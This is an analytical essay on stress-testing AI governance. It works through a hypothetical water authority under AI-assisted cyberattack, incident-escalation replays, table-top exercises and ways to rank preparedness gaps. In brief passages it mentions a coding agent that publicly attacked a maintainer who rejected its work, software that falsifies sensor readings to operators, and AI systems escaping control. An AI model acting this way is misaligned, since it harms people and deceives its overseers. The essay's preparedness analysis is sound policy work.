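Attackers were using AI widely by the end of 2026, though in more ordinary ways than in RAND's scenario. On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of Britain's NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents over the coming months. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne blamed weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, which AI now lets attackers find and exploit on a much larger scale. At the time, officials could point to a surge in newly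 discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were combining security-testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new. In the agency's view, established security practices still apply despite AI, but organisations that neglect the basics now have less room for error.

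If the NCSC is right, most of the victims that autumn needed better passwords and prompt updates more than faster attribution or a national off switch. Utilities should probably start with these too, although some of their old controllers cannot accept updates. The agency's judgement covers only the attacks it saw and may not hold for long. In December it published a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

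The American warning was more directly about infrastructure. FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), issued on 5 December, reports AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors around the world. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explains that "super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has told agencies to use for AI. Skinner adds that the government's cybersecurity agency had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools, including some on infrastructure organisations.

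The FBI did not name the attackers, though the campaigns had been under way for more than a month. This is consistent with the RAND participants' concern about slow attribution, although the FBI may know more than it has published. The warning is weaker evidence about physical damage, because the signs of attack it lists include password guessing, probing of login pages and accounts created within seconds, which are typical of break-ins to office and cloud systems.

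The FBI advises organisations to cancel stolen passwords and isolate affected systems automatically, because AI-assisted attackers move faster than staff can. Cancelling a password is usually harmless, but isolating a pump controller could stop the pump. A water authority might automate password cancellation everywhere, but automate isolation only at sites that can run without the network, for example because they have a float valve. At other sites, it would need an operator present before it could safely disconnect anything.

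In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) reported that Britain faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Training the operators the water authority lacks would take 24 months, so it would take up that entire period even if it started that day.

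## Using the gaps to stress-test governance

A governance stress test puts an institution's rules, powers and decision procedures through a demanding scenario to find where they fail. For example, a water authority with 240 trained operators could still run out of water if nobody ordered them to the pumps in time. The list of gaps helps planners choose what to test, because a rule is more likely to fail if it relies on a capacity the institution lacks.

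### From a gap to a test

The planners first choose a rule or procedure, then write a scenario that can't end well unless it works. At the water authority, they choose the procedure for ordering manual operation, under which the duty manager consults the chief executive. In their scenario, the control systems fail at all 40 sites on a winter night while the chief executive is on a long flight.

Before running the test, the planners write down what would count as failure. The authority has 12 hours of stored water, and it fails if the water runs out before staff are running the pumps by hand. If the planners set the limit afterwards, people who had taken 13 hours would probably argue that this was close enough.

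The table gives illustrative times, in hours, for the present procedure and for one with an escalation threshold. Under the second procedure, the duty manager could give the order alone if there were false readings at more than one site.

| Step | Present procedure | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the attack | 3 | 3 |
| Decide on manual operation | 5 | 1 |
| Take over the pumps | 6 | 6 |
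| Total | 14 | 10 |

The present procedure takes two hours too long. With the threshold, it finishes with two hours to spare, and no one has to drive faster or learn a new skill.

The threshold does not increase the number of operators, though. In the unannounced drill, 54 people were running sites within six hours, enough for 27 of the 40 sites. The other 13 would still run dry, and if each serves 25,000 people, 325,000 customers would lose water. So both authority and staffing had failed. If the planners had looked only at staffing, they could have spent 24 months training people who would have received the order too late.

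The last step is to revise the list of gaps. Detection and takeover use nine of the 12 hours, which leaves at most three for the decision. The decision currently takes five hours, so the gap is two hours. The planners should also try to defeat their own remedy. For example, an attacker who knew about the threshold could falsify the readings at one site at a time, so the duty manager would never have the power to act alone.

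### Checking a rule on paper

The quickest kind of test takes about two hours. *The Futures Toolkit*, a 2024 guide from the UK Government Office for Science, calls it policy stress-testing or "wind tunnelling". Up to 16 people who know the policy split into groups. Each group takes one scenario, imagines that the world is as described, and decides whether the policy would hold up, need changing or be redundant.

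The guide warns against changing a scenario to make a favoured policy work, and against groupthink and defensiveness. A note on the same method from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet lists confirmation bias as a limitation. The department suggests asking what might "break" the policy. This question is best put to someone who did not write the policy.

The British template for these workshops, *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), replaces "redundant" with "will not work". This wording is better for a stress test because a rule that nobody needs in some scenario does little harm there, whereas a rule that people rely on could be disastrous if it fails.

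The scenario also cannot assume that the problem the rule addresses is already solved. The Government Office for Science deliberately left British policy responses out of its AI scenarios so that officials could add the policy they wanted to test. If a scenario assumed that regulators had already dealt with dangerous open-weight models, almost any rule about those models would pass the test.

The water authority could check its new threshold against the three scenarios it kept. In Open Frontier, where attackers generally outpace defenders, attacks might meet the threshold every few weeks and exhaust the crews, so the authority would need a rule for standing them down. In Transformation Economy, the systems are generally safe, but most people have handed their tasks to them. The duty manager could give the order in time and find that few operators had worked a valve by hand in years. In Take-Off,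 the pump-scheduling software may be the adversary, and it could report normal readings from every site. The threshold would not work unless the authority had gauges that the software could not reach.

*The Futures Toolkit* describes a single workshop as "rough and ready" and says that a complex policy may need several rounds. The workshop format works best while a rule is still a draft and easy to change. It can show that a power is missing or that a rule depends on the wrong instrument, but not how long a tired manager would hesitate at night.

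### Replaying past incidents

Where an institution has records, planners can apply a rule to past events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) compiled eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, drawing on AI law and on fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They applied the criteria to ten past incidents, asking whether and when each would have been escalated, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to find where the answer changed.

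Assessors apply the criteria in order, first discarding incidents that AI did not help to cause or that fall outside the rules' scope. They escalate at once if a model has helped someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has taken a model's parameters, or if the developer has lost control, even if no harm has followed yet. Otherwise, they group incidents that share a cause and consider near misses as well as how severe the harm is, how far it has spread across borders, and whether it is irreversible.

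| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate, for international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the Grok chatbot; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian-linked websites planting propaganda in AI training data |
| Alert, for support or shared information | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
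| Discard | An alleged ricin plot with no confirmed AI role; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe incidents in which AI had an obvious part, but were harder to apply to harms that accumulate. At the peak, people were using Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but an assessor rating each image separately might give it only 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale. Grouping the images made escalation possible. California's SB 53 has no provision for grouping, whereas DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, requires firms to combine related failures that share a cause.

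Gomez and colleagues also object to rules that apply only after harm is proven. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's parameters is a reportable incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage, which the developer may never see. International health rules, by contrast, require a country to report a single case of smallpox. Some harms also have no starting date. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule triggered by any such harm would always be triggered, so the researchers propose setting a baseline and escalating when the rate rises abnormally above it. A utility that sees attempted break-ins every day could use the same approach.

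According to Gomez and colleagues, a trigger also depends on definitions, which in turn depend on available data. The water authority's threshold of "false readings at more than one site" cannot be used as a trigger until someone has defined a false reading and installed a second gauge to reveal one.

The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face would make a good eleventh case. Depending on how loss of control is defined, the immediate trigger could have applied on the day OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the activity, or perhaps never. Only OpenAI had the alert, so even a government with a perfect rule would have needed OpenAI to notify it.

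The study has some weaknesses as a test. The researchers both wrote the criteria and graded the results, and they accept that other assessors might reach different judgements. They report that grouping made the deepfakes and the psychological harm severe enough to escalate, but also that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, which escalation on severity requires. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The school shooting case is a bigger problem for the design. The assessors discarded it because AI had not caused the attack, even though the alleged failure was that a company did not escalate a warning. Someone had also noticed all ten incidents, so the replay cannot show how many others would go unnoticed.

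Replays also reveal false alarms, which planners focused on disasters tend to neglect. Suppose that radio faults caused several of the water authority's sites to send false readings at the same time on six occasions in the past three years. The new threshold would have produced two false alarms a year. That is tolerable if each one costs a night's overtime, but not if each one interrupts the water supply.

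### Table-top exercises with governments

A table-top exercise is more useful than studying past incidents when the danger is new, or when the question is how ministers would use powers that overlap or conflict.

Shamir and colleagues ran three exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, using RAND's two-turn Day After format. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

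The crisis concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had public money and political support. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had some leverage over the developer, but using it meant admitting that governance had failed and damaging a company it had treated as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage.

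This second turn is well designed because it removes only the cooperation of a known developer, which shows which parts of the response depended on it. Participants suggested that governments use public funding and procurement to obtain more information from developers. That might work with FlowGPT's developer, but it would give governments little leverage over a foreign company that had already published its model.

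*Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger American series in the same format, with ten exercises and 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject experts. In the scenario, an accidentally released virus that was designed with AI causes a pandemic while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or merely added to it, and on how they weighed security against scientific and commercial progress.

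| Problem | European exercises | Viral Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Judging how serious the crisis is | No agreed point at which cyberattacks become a national crisis | Uncertainty about thresholds for escalation and deterrence |
| Knowing what is happening | No baseline of which systems were exposed, and no independent assessment of the model | A need for biological surveillance and early warning, the top priority |
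| Choosing a target | Reluctance to act against a state-backed developer, then an open-weight model that was harder to control | Whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on particular hostile groups |
| Watching or working with other countries | International negotiations too slow for the crisis | A need to monitor the spread of similar weapons |

The information participants needed depended on the scenario. Those facing a virus wanted to detect viruses, and those in the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to know who had attacked. Thresholds are a more interesting result because they mattered in both a cyber crisis and a pandemic. In Europe, officials without clear triggers debated what they were facing when they could have been responding. Somani and colleagues had found the same gap by reading company policies, and agreement between such different methods is more convincing than another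 exercise in the same format would be.

People in a table-top exercise can easily work around a bad rule without anyone noticing that it has failed. The facilitator could prevent this by handing out the actual legal text and asking, for every order, which power the minister is using. ITU's *Testing AI Governance Before Deployment* (2026), a conference session run with Bath Spa University, argues that table-top exercises rehearse who responds and how fast, and that no equivalent method exists for testing a treaty clause or regulation. The second claim is too strong, since replays and paper checks both test rules.

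### The model of bank stress tests

In a bank stress test, a supervisor describes a deep recession, the bank calculates its losses, and the supervisor checks whether enough capital would remain. Governance has no measure as convenient as capital, but time is probably the closest substitute if the institution has a real limit, such as stored water that would run out after 12 hours.

In 2024 the European Central Bank (ECB) applied the approach to cyberattacks. The scenario assumed that every preventive measure had failed and that an attack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems (ECB, 2024), so banks could not answer that their defences would have held. All 109 banks filled in a questionnaire and submitted documents. The ECB also required 28 of them to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and prove that it had worked, and supervisors visited those banks. Banks had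 to show that they could activate their crisis plans, work out which services were affected, keep operating by other means, inform customers and the police, and restore data from backups.

A water regulator could copy this arrangement fairly directly, with a questionnaire for every utility and a timed drill at a quarter of them. It would probably want to publish more than the ECB did. The ECB gave each bank individual feedback and announced that banks had response and recovery frameworks but needed to improve them, but it did not say how many fell short. It also expects banks to meet their own recovery objectives, which raises the same problem as the Texan targets.

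Britain is moving towards stress tests for AI in its financial system. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests and give up what it called a "wait and see" approach, according to BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say*. The Bank of England rejected that description in April, saying it was already running simulations focused on "herding", in which AI trading agents react to a shock in the same way and worsen a sell-off (Insurance Journal, 2026). In October, the Bank was also considering AI turmoil as one option for its next exercise covering the whole financial system, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

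In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, the Bank's governor, Bailey (2026), wrote in July that future cyberattack tests would probably have to give more weight to failures at many firms at once and through shared suppliers, with less time to respond. The letter also describes a danger that tests limited to hostile attacks would miss. If AI finds many more flaws, firms have to install many more repairs, and each repair can itself cause an outage. If, for illustration, each repair independently had a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, the chance of at least one in a month with 20 repairs would be 1 − 0.995^20, or about 10%. With 100 repairs, it would be about 39%.

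By November the Bank of England had made firmer plans. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) judged that more capable AI agents and open-weight models were making cyber and operational risks more prominent. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 cyber and operational test will include a scenario involving the most capable AI models. A separate exercise in December 2026 was to examine how the financial authorities would coordinate if several AI incidents happened at once.

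The slow timetable may be the main problem. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the 2026 test, about the failure of a cloud provider, began in April and its findings will be published in summer 2027. On the same timetable, findings from the AI test would appear in summer 2028, when its assumptions about AI could be badly out of date. Participation is also voluntary, so a firm that expected to do badly could decline. The December exercise is less thorough, but officials can use it to find out sooner whether they have each other's contact details.

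### Choosing between the designs

| Design | When it fits | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Check on paper | The rule is a draft, or several futures would strain it differently | How quickly people would act |
| Replay | Good records exist and the rule is precise enough to apply | Dangers with no precedent, and incidents nobody noticed |
| Table-top exercise | The danger is new, or powers and interests conflict | Whether equipment and crews would perform |
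| Quantitative test | There is a measurable limit, and someone can demand evidence | Anything outside the chosen measure |

An institution can use the simpler designs to prepare for the more demanding ones. The water authority could rewrite its threshold after a paper check, apply it to old alarm logs, and test it in a tabletop exercise with duty managers before calling out 90 operators at night. Each stage would remove mistakes that would otherwise waste the next one.

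### How far to trust an exercise

The three European exercises involved between 45 and 60 officials. Even if a randomly chosen group had only a 37% chance of raising an issue, all three groups would raise it about one time in 20, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. For ten groups to all raise it that often, each would need a 74% chance. Repeating an exercise with more groups therefore gives better evidence of how likely an issue is to come up. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page says that its centre has run hundreds of simulations.

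Repeating an exercise cannot correct for the way organisers choose participants. In the Robot Insurgency series, many of the officials were already interested in AI, and Smith and colleagues found others through recommendations from invitees and from RAND's own AI experts.

The designers influence the results too. Participants in that series discussed courses of action that others had prepared, and RAND's analysts picked out the key issues from the notes. A second team could code the same notes without seeing the first team's list, which would at least show how much the results depend on the analyst. The UK AI Security Institute, whose work includes evaluating AI models, was one of the organisations behind the European exercises, and one finding was that governments need independent capacity to evaluate AI models. That finding may well be right, but the designers were likely to write a scenario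 in which such capacity mattered.

Exercises also produce no real outcome to compare with the decisions made in them. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes a participant saying that there is "no plan, no manual" for such events. The institute concluded that current models of crisis response may be too slow for them. Neither statement is a measurement, since the participant may not have known of a plan and the exercise did not compare a slow response with a fast one.

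Readers can often spot a finding that merely restates the scenario by asking whether the designers could have written it before the participants arrived. The designers of FlowGPT gave its developer state backing and then introduced an open-weight rival, so it is hardly surprising that officials found the developer awkward to confront and the rival hard to control. The finding that officials spent their time arguing about whether they were in a crisis is more informative, because nothing in the scenario obliged them to do so.

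RAND replies that exercises are meant to find questions and should not be read as estimates of what would happen. Girven, one of the programme's researchers, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues likewise recommend games for problems in which nobody yet knows which factors matter.

This answers the complaint about small samples well when the finding is that something is missing. If one group finds that no minister has the power to disconnect a power plant, a lawyer can check the statute, so it doesn't matter that only 15 people took part. The answer works less well for rankings. Participants in Viral Uplift called biological surveillance the highest-priority need, but they were comparing it with other needs in a crisis that began with a virus, and another scenario might have produced a different order. Girven also describes the exercises as a growing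 "empirical base" for understanding how people reason about advanced AI, which is a larger claim than that they help find questions, and it needs better evidence.

Someone has to answer any questions that come up in exercises. A European government could draft a threshold for a national cyber crisis and replay it against the attacks of autumn 2026 to see on which day, if any, ministers would have had to meet. The water authority could test its duty managers at night and record how many gave the order within an hour.

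## Ranking the gaps and getting them closed

The water authority's planners have found several gaps. The authority is 186 operators short, the order for manual operation comes two hours too late, and nobody has listed which controllers can accept new encryption. The authority can't work on every gap at once, so it has to decide which to fix first, which to fix later and which to accept.

### Effect, recurrence and cost

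The most direct way to rank a gap is to ask how much closing it would improve the outcome. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this is usually straightforward within a single scenario. The rescue force in Iran had to reach the embassy before it could attack, so reliable transport came first.

Gaps can interact, though. In the stress test, extra operators would have received the order too late to help, so adding them alone seems to prevent no outages. If the authority also fixes its decision procedure, the extra operators save another 13 sites.

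Planners who use several scenarios can also count how often each gap recurs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect a few needs to appear in every scenario, which probably makes them a high priority. Other needs are decisive in one scenario and irrelevant in another. Defeating air defences, for example, doesn't matter when the enemy has none. Counting favours remedies with many uses, which is mostly sensible, but a rare scenario can be bad enough to justify a remedy with only one use, and the guide gives the land-based nuclear missile as an example. The count also depends on who chose the scenarios. If three out of five describe slightly different criminal gangs, any gap that matters against criminals is counted three times.

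The cost and speed of the remedy can overturn both of these rankings. Suppose the authority needs its board's approval before it can ask customers to use less water. Next to a shortage of 186 operators this looks trivial, but the board could fix it at its next meeting by approving a notice in advance. If staff sent the notice when they detected the attack, three hours after it began, and customers then used 20% less, the remaining nine hours of water would last

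9 / 0.8 = 11.25 hours.

The tanks would run dry after 14.25 hours instead of 12. These figures are illustrative, but few purchases would add as much time for so little money.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff would recommend a fix like this even for the lowest-ranked gap, because it costs next to nothing. Gaps need ranking only when they compete for the same money or people, and the notice takes nothing away from the operators. Planners should therefore look for remedies before they debate the order at length. They should also check how long a nearly free fix would take, especially if it needs new legislation.

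### Scores and weights

For gaps that do compete, many institutions use weighted scores. Kamel and Gallup (2022), in *Quantifying, Visualizing, and Tracking Capability Gaps*, a study for the US Navy, describe the usual method. Assessors score each option on several criteria and give each criterion a weight. They then multiply each score by its weight and add the results:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

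Their small example has three options and weights of 1, 2 and 3. The last column of the table swaps the second and third weights.

| Option | Scores | Weights 1, 2, 3 (added) | Weights 1, 2, 3 (multiplied) | Weights 1, 3, 2 (added) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 2, 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| B | 3, 1, 3 | **14** | 81 | 12 |
| C | 3, 2, 2 | 13 | **96** | **13** |

B wins with the original weights, but C wins after the swap. C also wins with the original weights under a different formula, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Multiplying penalises B heavily for its single score of 1. This is more realistic when one missing element makes the others useless. Operators with excellent training but no legal authority to disconnect a site cannot do the job, yet adding the scores would let the training make up for the missing authority.

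The first criterion has no effect on the order, because every option scores 3. Kamel and Gallup suggest setting weights by asking how much the difference between the best and worst option matters. A criterion on which all the options are alike then gets little weight, however important it sounds. They advise running the calculation with several sets of weights if people still disagree. Option A comes last in every column above, so its place is much more certain than the order of B and C. If B and C always take the top two places with similar scores, choosing either one loses little.

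The Joint Chiefs of Staff prefer to try weights that reflect different priorities and see which ones change the recommendation. They say that asking senior officials to set the weights almost never works, because the officials are hard to reach, disagree with each other, often have no settled priorities, and may reject the result anyway.

### Portfolios for the water authority

A ranked list also doesn't show how measures work together. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore recommend portfolios, sets of measures built around a common theme. One theme is cost, with three versions: the best result with unlimited money, the best result at no added cost, and the best result after a specified budget cut. Comparing the first two shows what extra money would buy. The third shows where the institution is spending money on measures that contribute little.

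Earlier calculations gave each of the water authority's sites an equal share of the customers. In fact, 15 of the 40 sites serve 80% of them. Running those 15 around the clock takes

15 sites × 2 operators × 3 shifts = 90 operators.

An operator at one of these sites keeps nearly 8,900 customers supplied, compared with about 1,300 at one of the other 25. The authority should send its crews to the large sites first, which costs nothing.

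The 54 operators who succeeded in the drill could cover nine of the large sites. A mutual-aid pact with neighbouring utilities would make another 60 people available. At the same 60% turnout, 36 of them would arrive, bringing the total to 90. The pact would take six months to arrange, so it would be ready before the planners' earliest estimate of when attackers will have the technology. The table assumes that the large sites are of equal size and that the neighbours lend staff in return for a promise to do the same. All the figures are illustrative.

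| Portfolio | Main measures | Ready after | Customers with round-the-clock cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited cost | 186 more operators who turn up when called | 24 months | 1,000,000 |
| No added cost | Mutual-aid pact, with crews sent to the 15 largest sites | 6 months | 800,000 |
| Reduced cost | Existing crews sent to nine large sites; classroom refresher courses cancelled | At once | 480,000 |

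The pact leaves 200,000 customers, one in five, without cover. Supplying them would take another 150 operators, or float valves at the 25 small sites. Until then, the authority needs a plan to bring them bottled water, and it should tell them they aren't covered. Reporting only that the authority had "closed the gap at its priority sites" would be accurate but would mislead these customers.

Ninety operators are also exactly enough, which leaves nobody to cover for illness. The neighbours' staff would have to learn unfamiliar valves, and an attack on the whole region would keep them at their own sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff worried similarly that a planned military network might never arrive. They suggested one portfolio that assumed the network, one that did without it, and one that used it with a hedge. The authority's hedge could be float valves at six of the large sites. At six operators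 a site, these would free 36 people, the same number that the pact provides.

Testing different priorities is also useful here. If one of the small sites supplies a hospital, the authority may want to cover it instead of a large site, which would leave about 53,000 other customers without water. The board should make that choice before an attack, so that a duty manager doesn't have to make it during one.

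When money arrives in stages, funding everything under the top-ranked heading first can give a lopsided result. The Pentagon team that studied biometrics in 2006 considered and rejected that approach, and instead split its first increment, of about $230 million, across three problems: it funded the five most important remedies for slow matching, every remedy for poor data sharing and the top two for inaccurate matching. Officials who could afford only this increment would still have bought something that worked. Two further increments, of $42 million and $28 million, covered the remaining remedies.

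### Twenty policies for five futures

In *AI Preparedness*, the think tank Centre for Future Generations looks for measures that Europe should take however AI develops, much like the no-regret measures that participants in RAND's exercises wanted.

It uses five scenarios. In Plateau, progress slows while open-weight models spread. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. In Arms Race, the United States and China compete and treat safety as secondary. In Diplomacy, an incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk leads governments to negotiate. In Takeoff, AI systems automate their own research.

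CFG started with more than forty policies, inspired by its earlier research. Evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty of implementation, and robustness across the scenarios. They also stated their overall confidence in each policy and picked their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty policies that performed well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to those with high confidence and many top-ten votes. It marked a policy as potentially controversial if three or more evaluators saw a serious downside to it in a particular scenario.

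CFG rates six of the twenty as very urgent:

- a unified European capital market;
- hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay;
- special zones with fast permits for computing centres;
- AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure;
- research to make AI models harder to misuse;
- basic research on AI safety.

The other fourteen range from a secure European data centre to tax systems that could cope if AI displaced workers. Seven of the twenty need legislation, nine need money and four need both. Half concern only AI, and the rest extend to fields such as energy and finance.

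The entry on capital markets shows how the ratings work. CFG considers the policy very urgent, very difficult and politically unpromising. It calls the policy critical in the Big AI and Arms Race scenarios, where access to capital decides who can compete. It rates the policy as essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. CFG gives a reason for each judgement, so readers can dispute it.

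The votes are much weaker evidence of robustness, since the evaluators may have agreed because they shared the same assumptions. An evaluator who is convinced that Big AI is coming may also give top-ten votes to the policies that suit it. Giving those votes extra weight then biases the list towards policies that suit the future the evaluators expect, which the method was supposed to prevent.

Averages can also hide a policy's failure in one scenario. Suppose one policy scores 4 out of 5 in every scenario, and another scores 5 in four scenarios and 0 in Takeoff. Both average 4, but only the first is robust. The lowest score is a better test of robustness, and asking a sceptic to argue for a lower one would improve the test further. CFG's warning for policies with a serious downside partly addresses this problem.

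The list also leaves out most measures that matter in only one scenario. CFG says it preferred robust and tractable policies to highly scenario-specific or politically difficult ones. That is reasonable for a general programme, but a power to contain an AI system that has escaped control might be indispensable in one of the five scenarios and useless in the rest. Europe would need a second, shorter list of such measures, ranked by how bad it would be to lack them.

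CFG warns governments against picking from the twenty policies because they depend on each other. A shared European AI laboratory, for example, would need the computing centres. "Partial implementation doesn't deliver partial results," CFG writes. If so, a government that can afford only half the policies needs to know which ones would work without the rest. The six urgent policies are a start, but CFG chose them for their urgency, not because they would work as a set without the others.

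### Measures drafted before a crisis

Politics can keep a gap open even when everyone knows the remedy. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British institute Chatham House, argues that binding international rules for advanced AI are nearly impossible at present because the United States sees no reason to restrain its companies by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to its companies' models. A serious AI crisis could briefly weaken this resistance, so the paper recommends having draft rules ready.

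The paper proposes that governments draft "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks and modular agreements now, including red lines for unacceptable AI risks. National AI safety institutes, many of which now only advise or monitor, would get formal powers to respond in a crisis. Governments would define in advance the conditions that trigger their emergency decisions, subject to democratic accountability. The paper also recommends technical tools, such as procedures for shutting a model down, and diplomatic back-channels like the Cold War hotlines.

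Drafting legislation early shortens the lead time, because only the final approval has to wait for the crisis. After a pandemic exercise in 2016, British officials drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In March 2020 they adapted it for COVID-19, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week. This left members of Parliament only a few days to examine very broad powers.

Wilkinson and colleagues base their case on earlier crises. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter international rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led to stronger national cyber authorities. They treat the disjointed global response to COVID-19 mainly as a warning. They conclude that reform worked best when it could build on existing institutions and expertise. A few well-known cases can't show how often crises produce good rules, and Wilkinson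 and colleagues concede that crises have not done so reliably.

Agreeing on red lines may be the hardest part, because the disagreements that prevent a treaty today could also prevent governments from agreeing what it should forbid. A text drafted in advance may also not suit the crisis that occurs. If officials have a draft about escaped AI systems when an AI failure freezes the financial markets, they may be tempted to use it. Putting an expiry date in every draft would limit the damage, as would letting legislators examine the text while they still have time to read it.

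### Where the money went

Communities in the United States have reported their weakest areas to the federal government for years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, checked whether grant money went to those areas. Its *National Preparedness* (2020) covers about $8.3 billion in FEMA grants from 2013 to 2018. States, cities and other recipients directed about 87% of it to response, prevention and general abilities such as coordination, which they already rated highest. About 1%, or $78 million, went to recovery, and only $2.4 million of that went to housing for disaster victims.

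The table shows the share of state and territorial ratings that put each area in the lowest category.

| Area | 2013 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster housing | 56% | 51% |
| Economic recovery | 55% | 43% |
| Cybersecurity | 54% | 46% |
| Natural and cultural resources | 52% | 38% |
| Security of supply chains | 42% | 43% |

GAO describes this as little to no change. That is fair for housing and supply chains but rather harsh for natural and cultural resources, which improved by 14 points. The states also rate themselves, and some lowered their ratings after the hurricanes of 2017 and 2018 showed that the earlier ones were too high.

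Communities' strong areas may be strong because the grants pay for them, so the spending pattern doesn't prove that the money was wasted. Officials in New York and North Carolina said they often use grants to maintain what they already have. Some counties spend the money on staff. One county official told the auditors that without a grant to offset the official's salary, the county would have no emergency department able to do much of the paperwork for federal disaster aid.

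The problem with housing, by contrast, was that many states thought it was someone else's job. The share that named the federal government as responsible rose from 46% to 53% between 2013 and 2017. North Carolina's officials argued that it would be unwise to buy and store temporary homes that the state might not need for years. That is a good argument for one state, but if all 50 make it and the federal government does not buy the homes either, disaster victims stay in emergency shelters.

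FEMA encouraged communities to spend more on their weak areas but did not require it, and GAO accepts that a requirement could have weakened other capabilities. FEMA officials also said the grants had to have some connection to terrorism. FEMA proposed a new grant for neglected and emerging needs, seeking $522 million one year and $430 million the next, but Congress did not approve it.

GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as implemented. In the first, GAO asked FEMA to work out what closing the gaps would take. GAO closed that recommendation after FEMA produced an investment strategy for six of 24 national gaps, with plans for the rest due in 2025 and 2026. An auditor can reasonably close a recommendation once the agency has followed it, but a reader could easily assume that the gaps have closed too.

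### Exercise Cygnus

In October 2016, about 950 people from British national and local bodies spent three days rehearsing their response to a severe influenza pandemic, in an exercise called Cygnus. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for the extreme demands of such a pandemic. It identified social care as a particular concern, because social care would have to look after many of the patients whom hospitals could not keep.

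The exercise identified gaps, but officials had completed fewer than half of the report's 22 recommendations when COVID-19 arrived. They had put some of the work aside to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The public could not press them to resume it, because the government did not publish the report until October 2020, months after a newspaper had obtained a copy.

In July 2024, the first report of the independent UK COVID-19 Inquiry found that the country's emergency planning had failed its citizens, and that better preparation might have avoided some of the human harm and financial cost. It also found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic by concentrating on influenza. Completing all 22 recommendations would therefore have helped with social care but left the country unable to test and trace people on a large scale.

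The competing work was understandable, because a no-deal exit had a date and a pandemic didn't. Preparedness is regularly put off in favour of work with a deadline, because nobody can point to the week in which the delay did harm. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make a similar point about the New Orleans levees, which failed in 2005. They write that even when people understand a risk, it is very hard to overcome "a long history of no disaster".

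### Needs without money

A gap can also stay open because the people who approve needs do not control the budget. Critics often made this complaint about the Pentagon's Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the process that grew out of Donald Rumsfeld's memo. On 20 August 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered it abolished.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform* reports the views of several former officials. Eric Felt, who had worked on space procurement for the Air Force, said the requirements, acquisition and budgeting processes were all broken, and the order ending JCIDS dealt with only one of them. A need could pass every review and still receive no funding, and William Greenwalt, a former deputy undersecretary, hoped to see an end to approved memos that "wither on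 the shelf".

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said the reviewers "never met a military service requirement they didn't like". If that is even roughly true, the process did not rank needs, because a council that approves every need leaves the choice to whoever writes the budget. Felt also pointed out that the most successful recent programmes had been exempt from JCIDS. This is weaker evidence against JCIDS than it seems, because a programme with powerful supporters is more likely to get both an exemption and funding.

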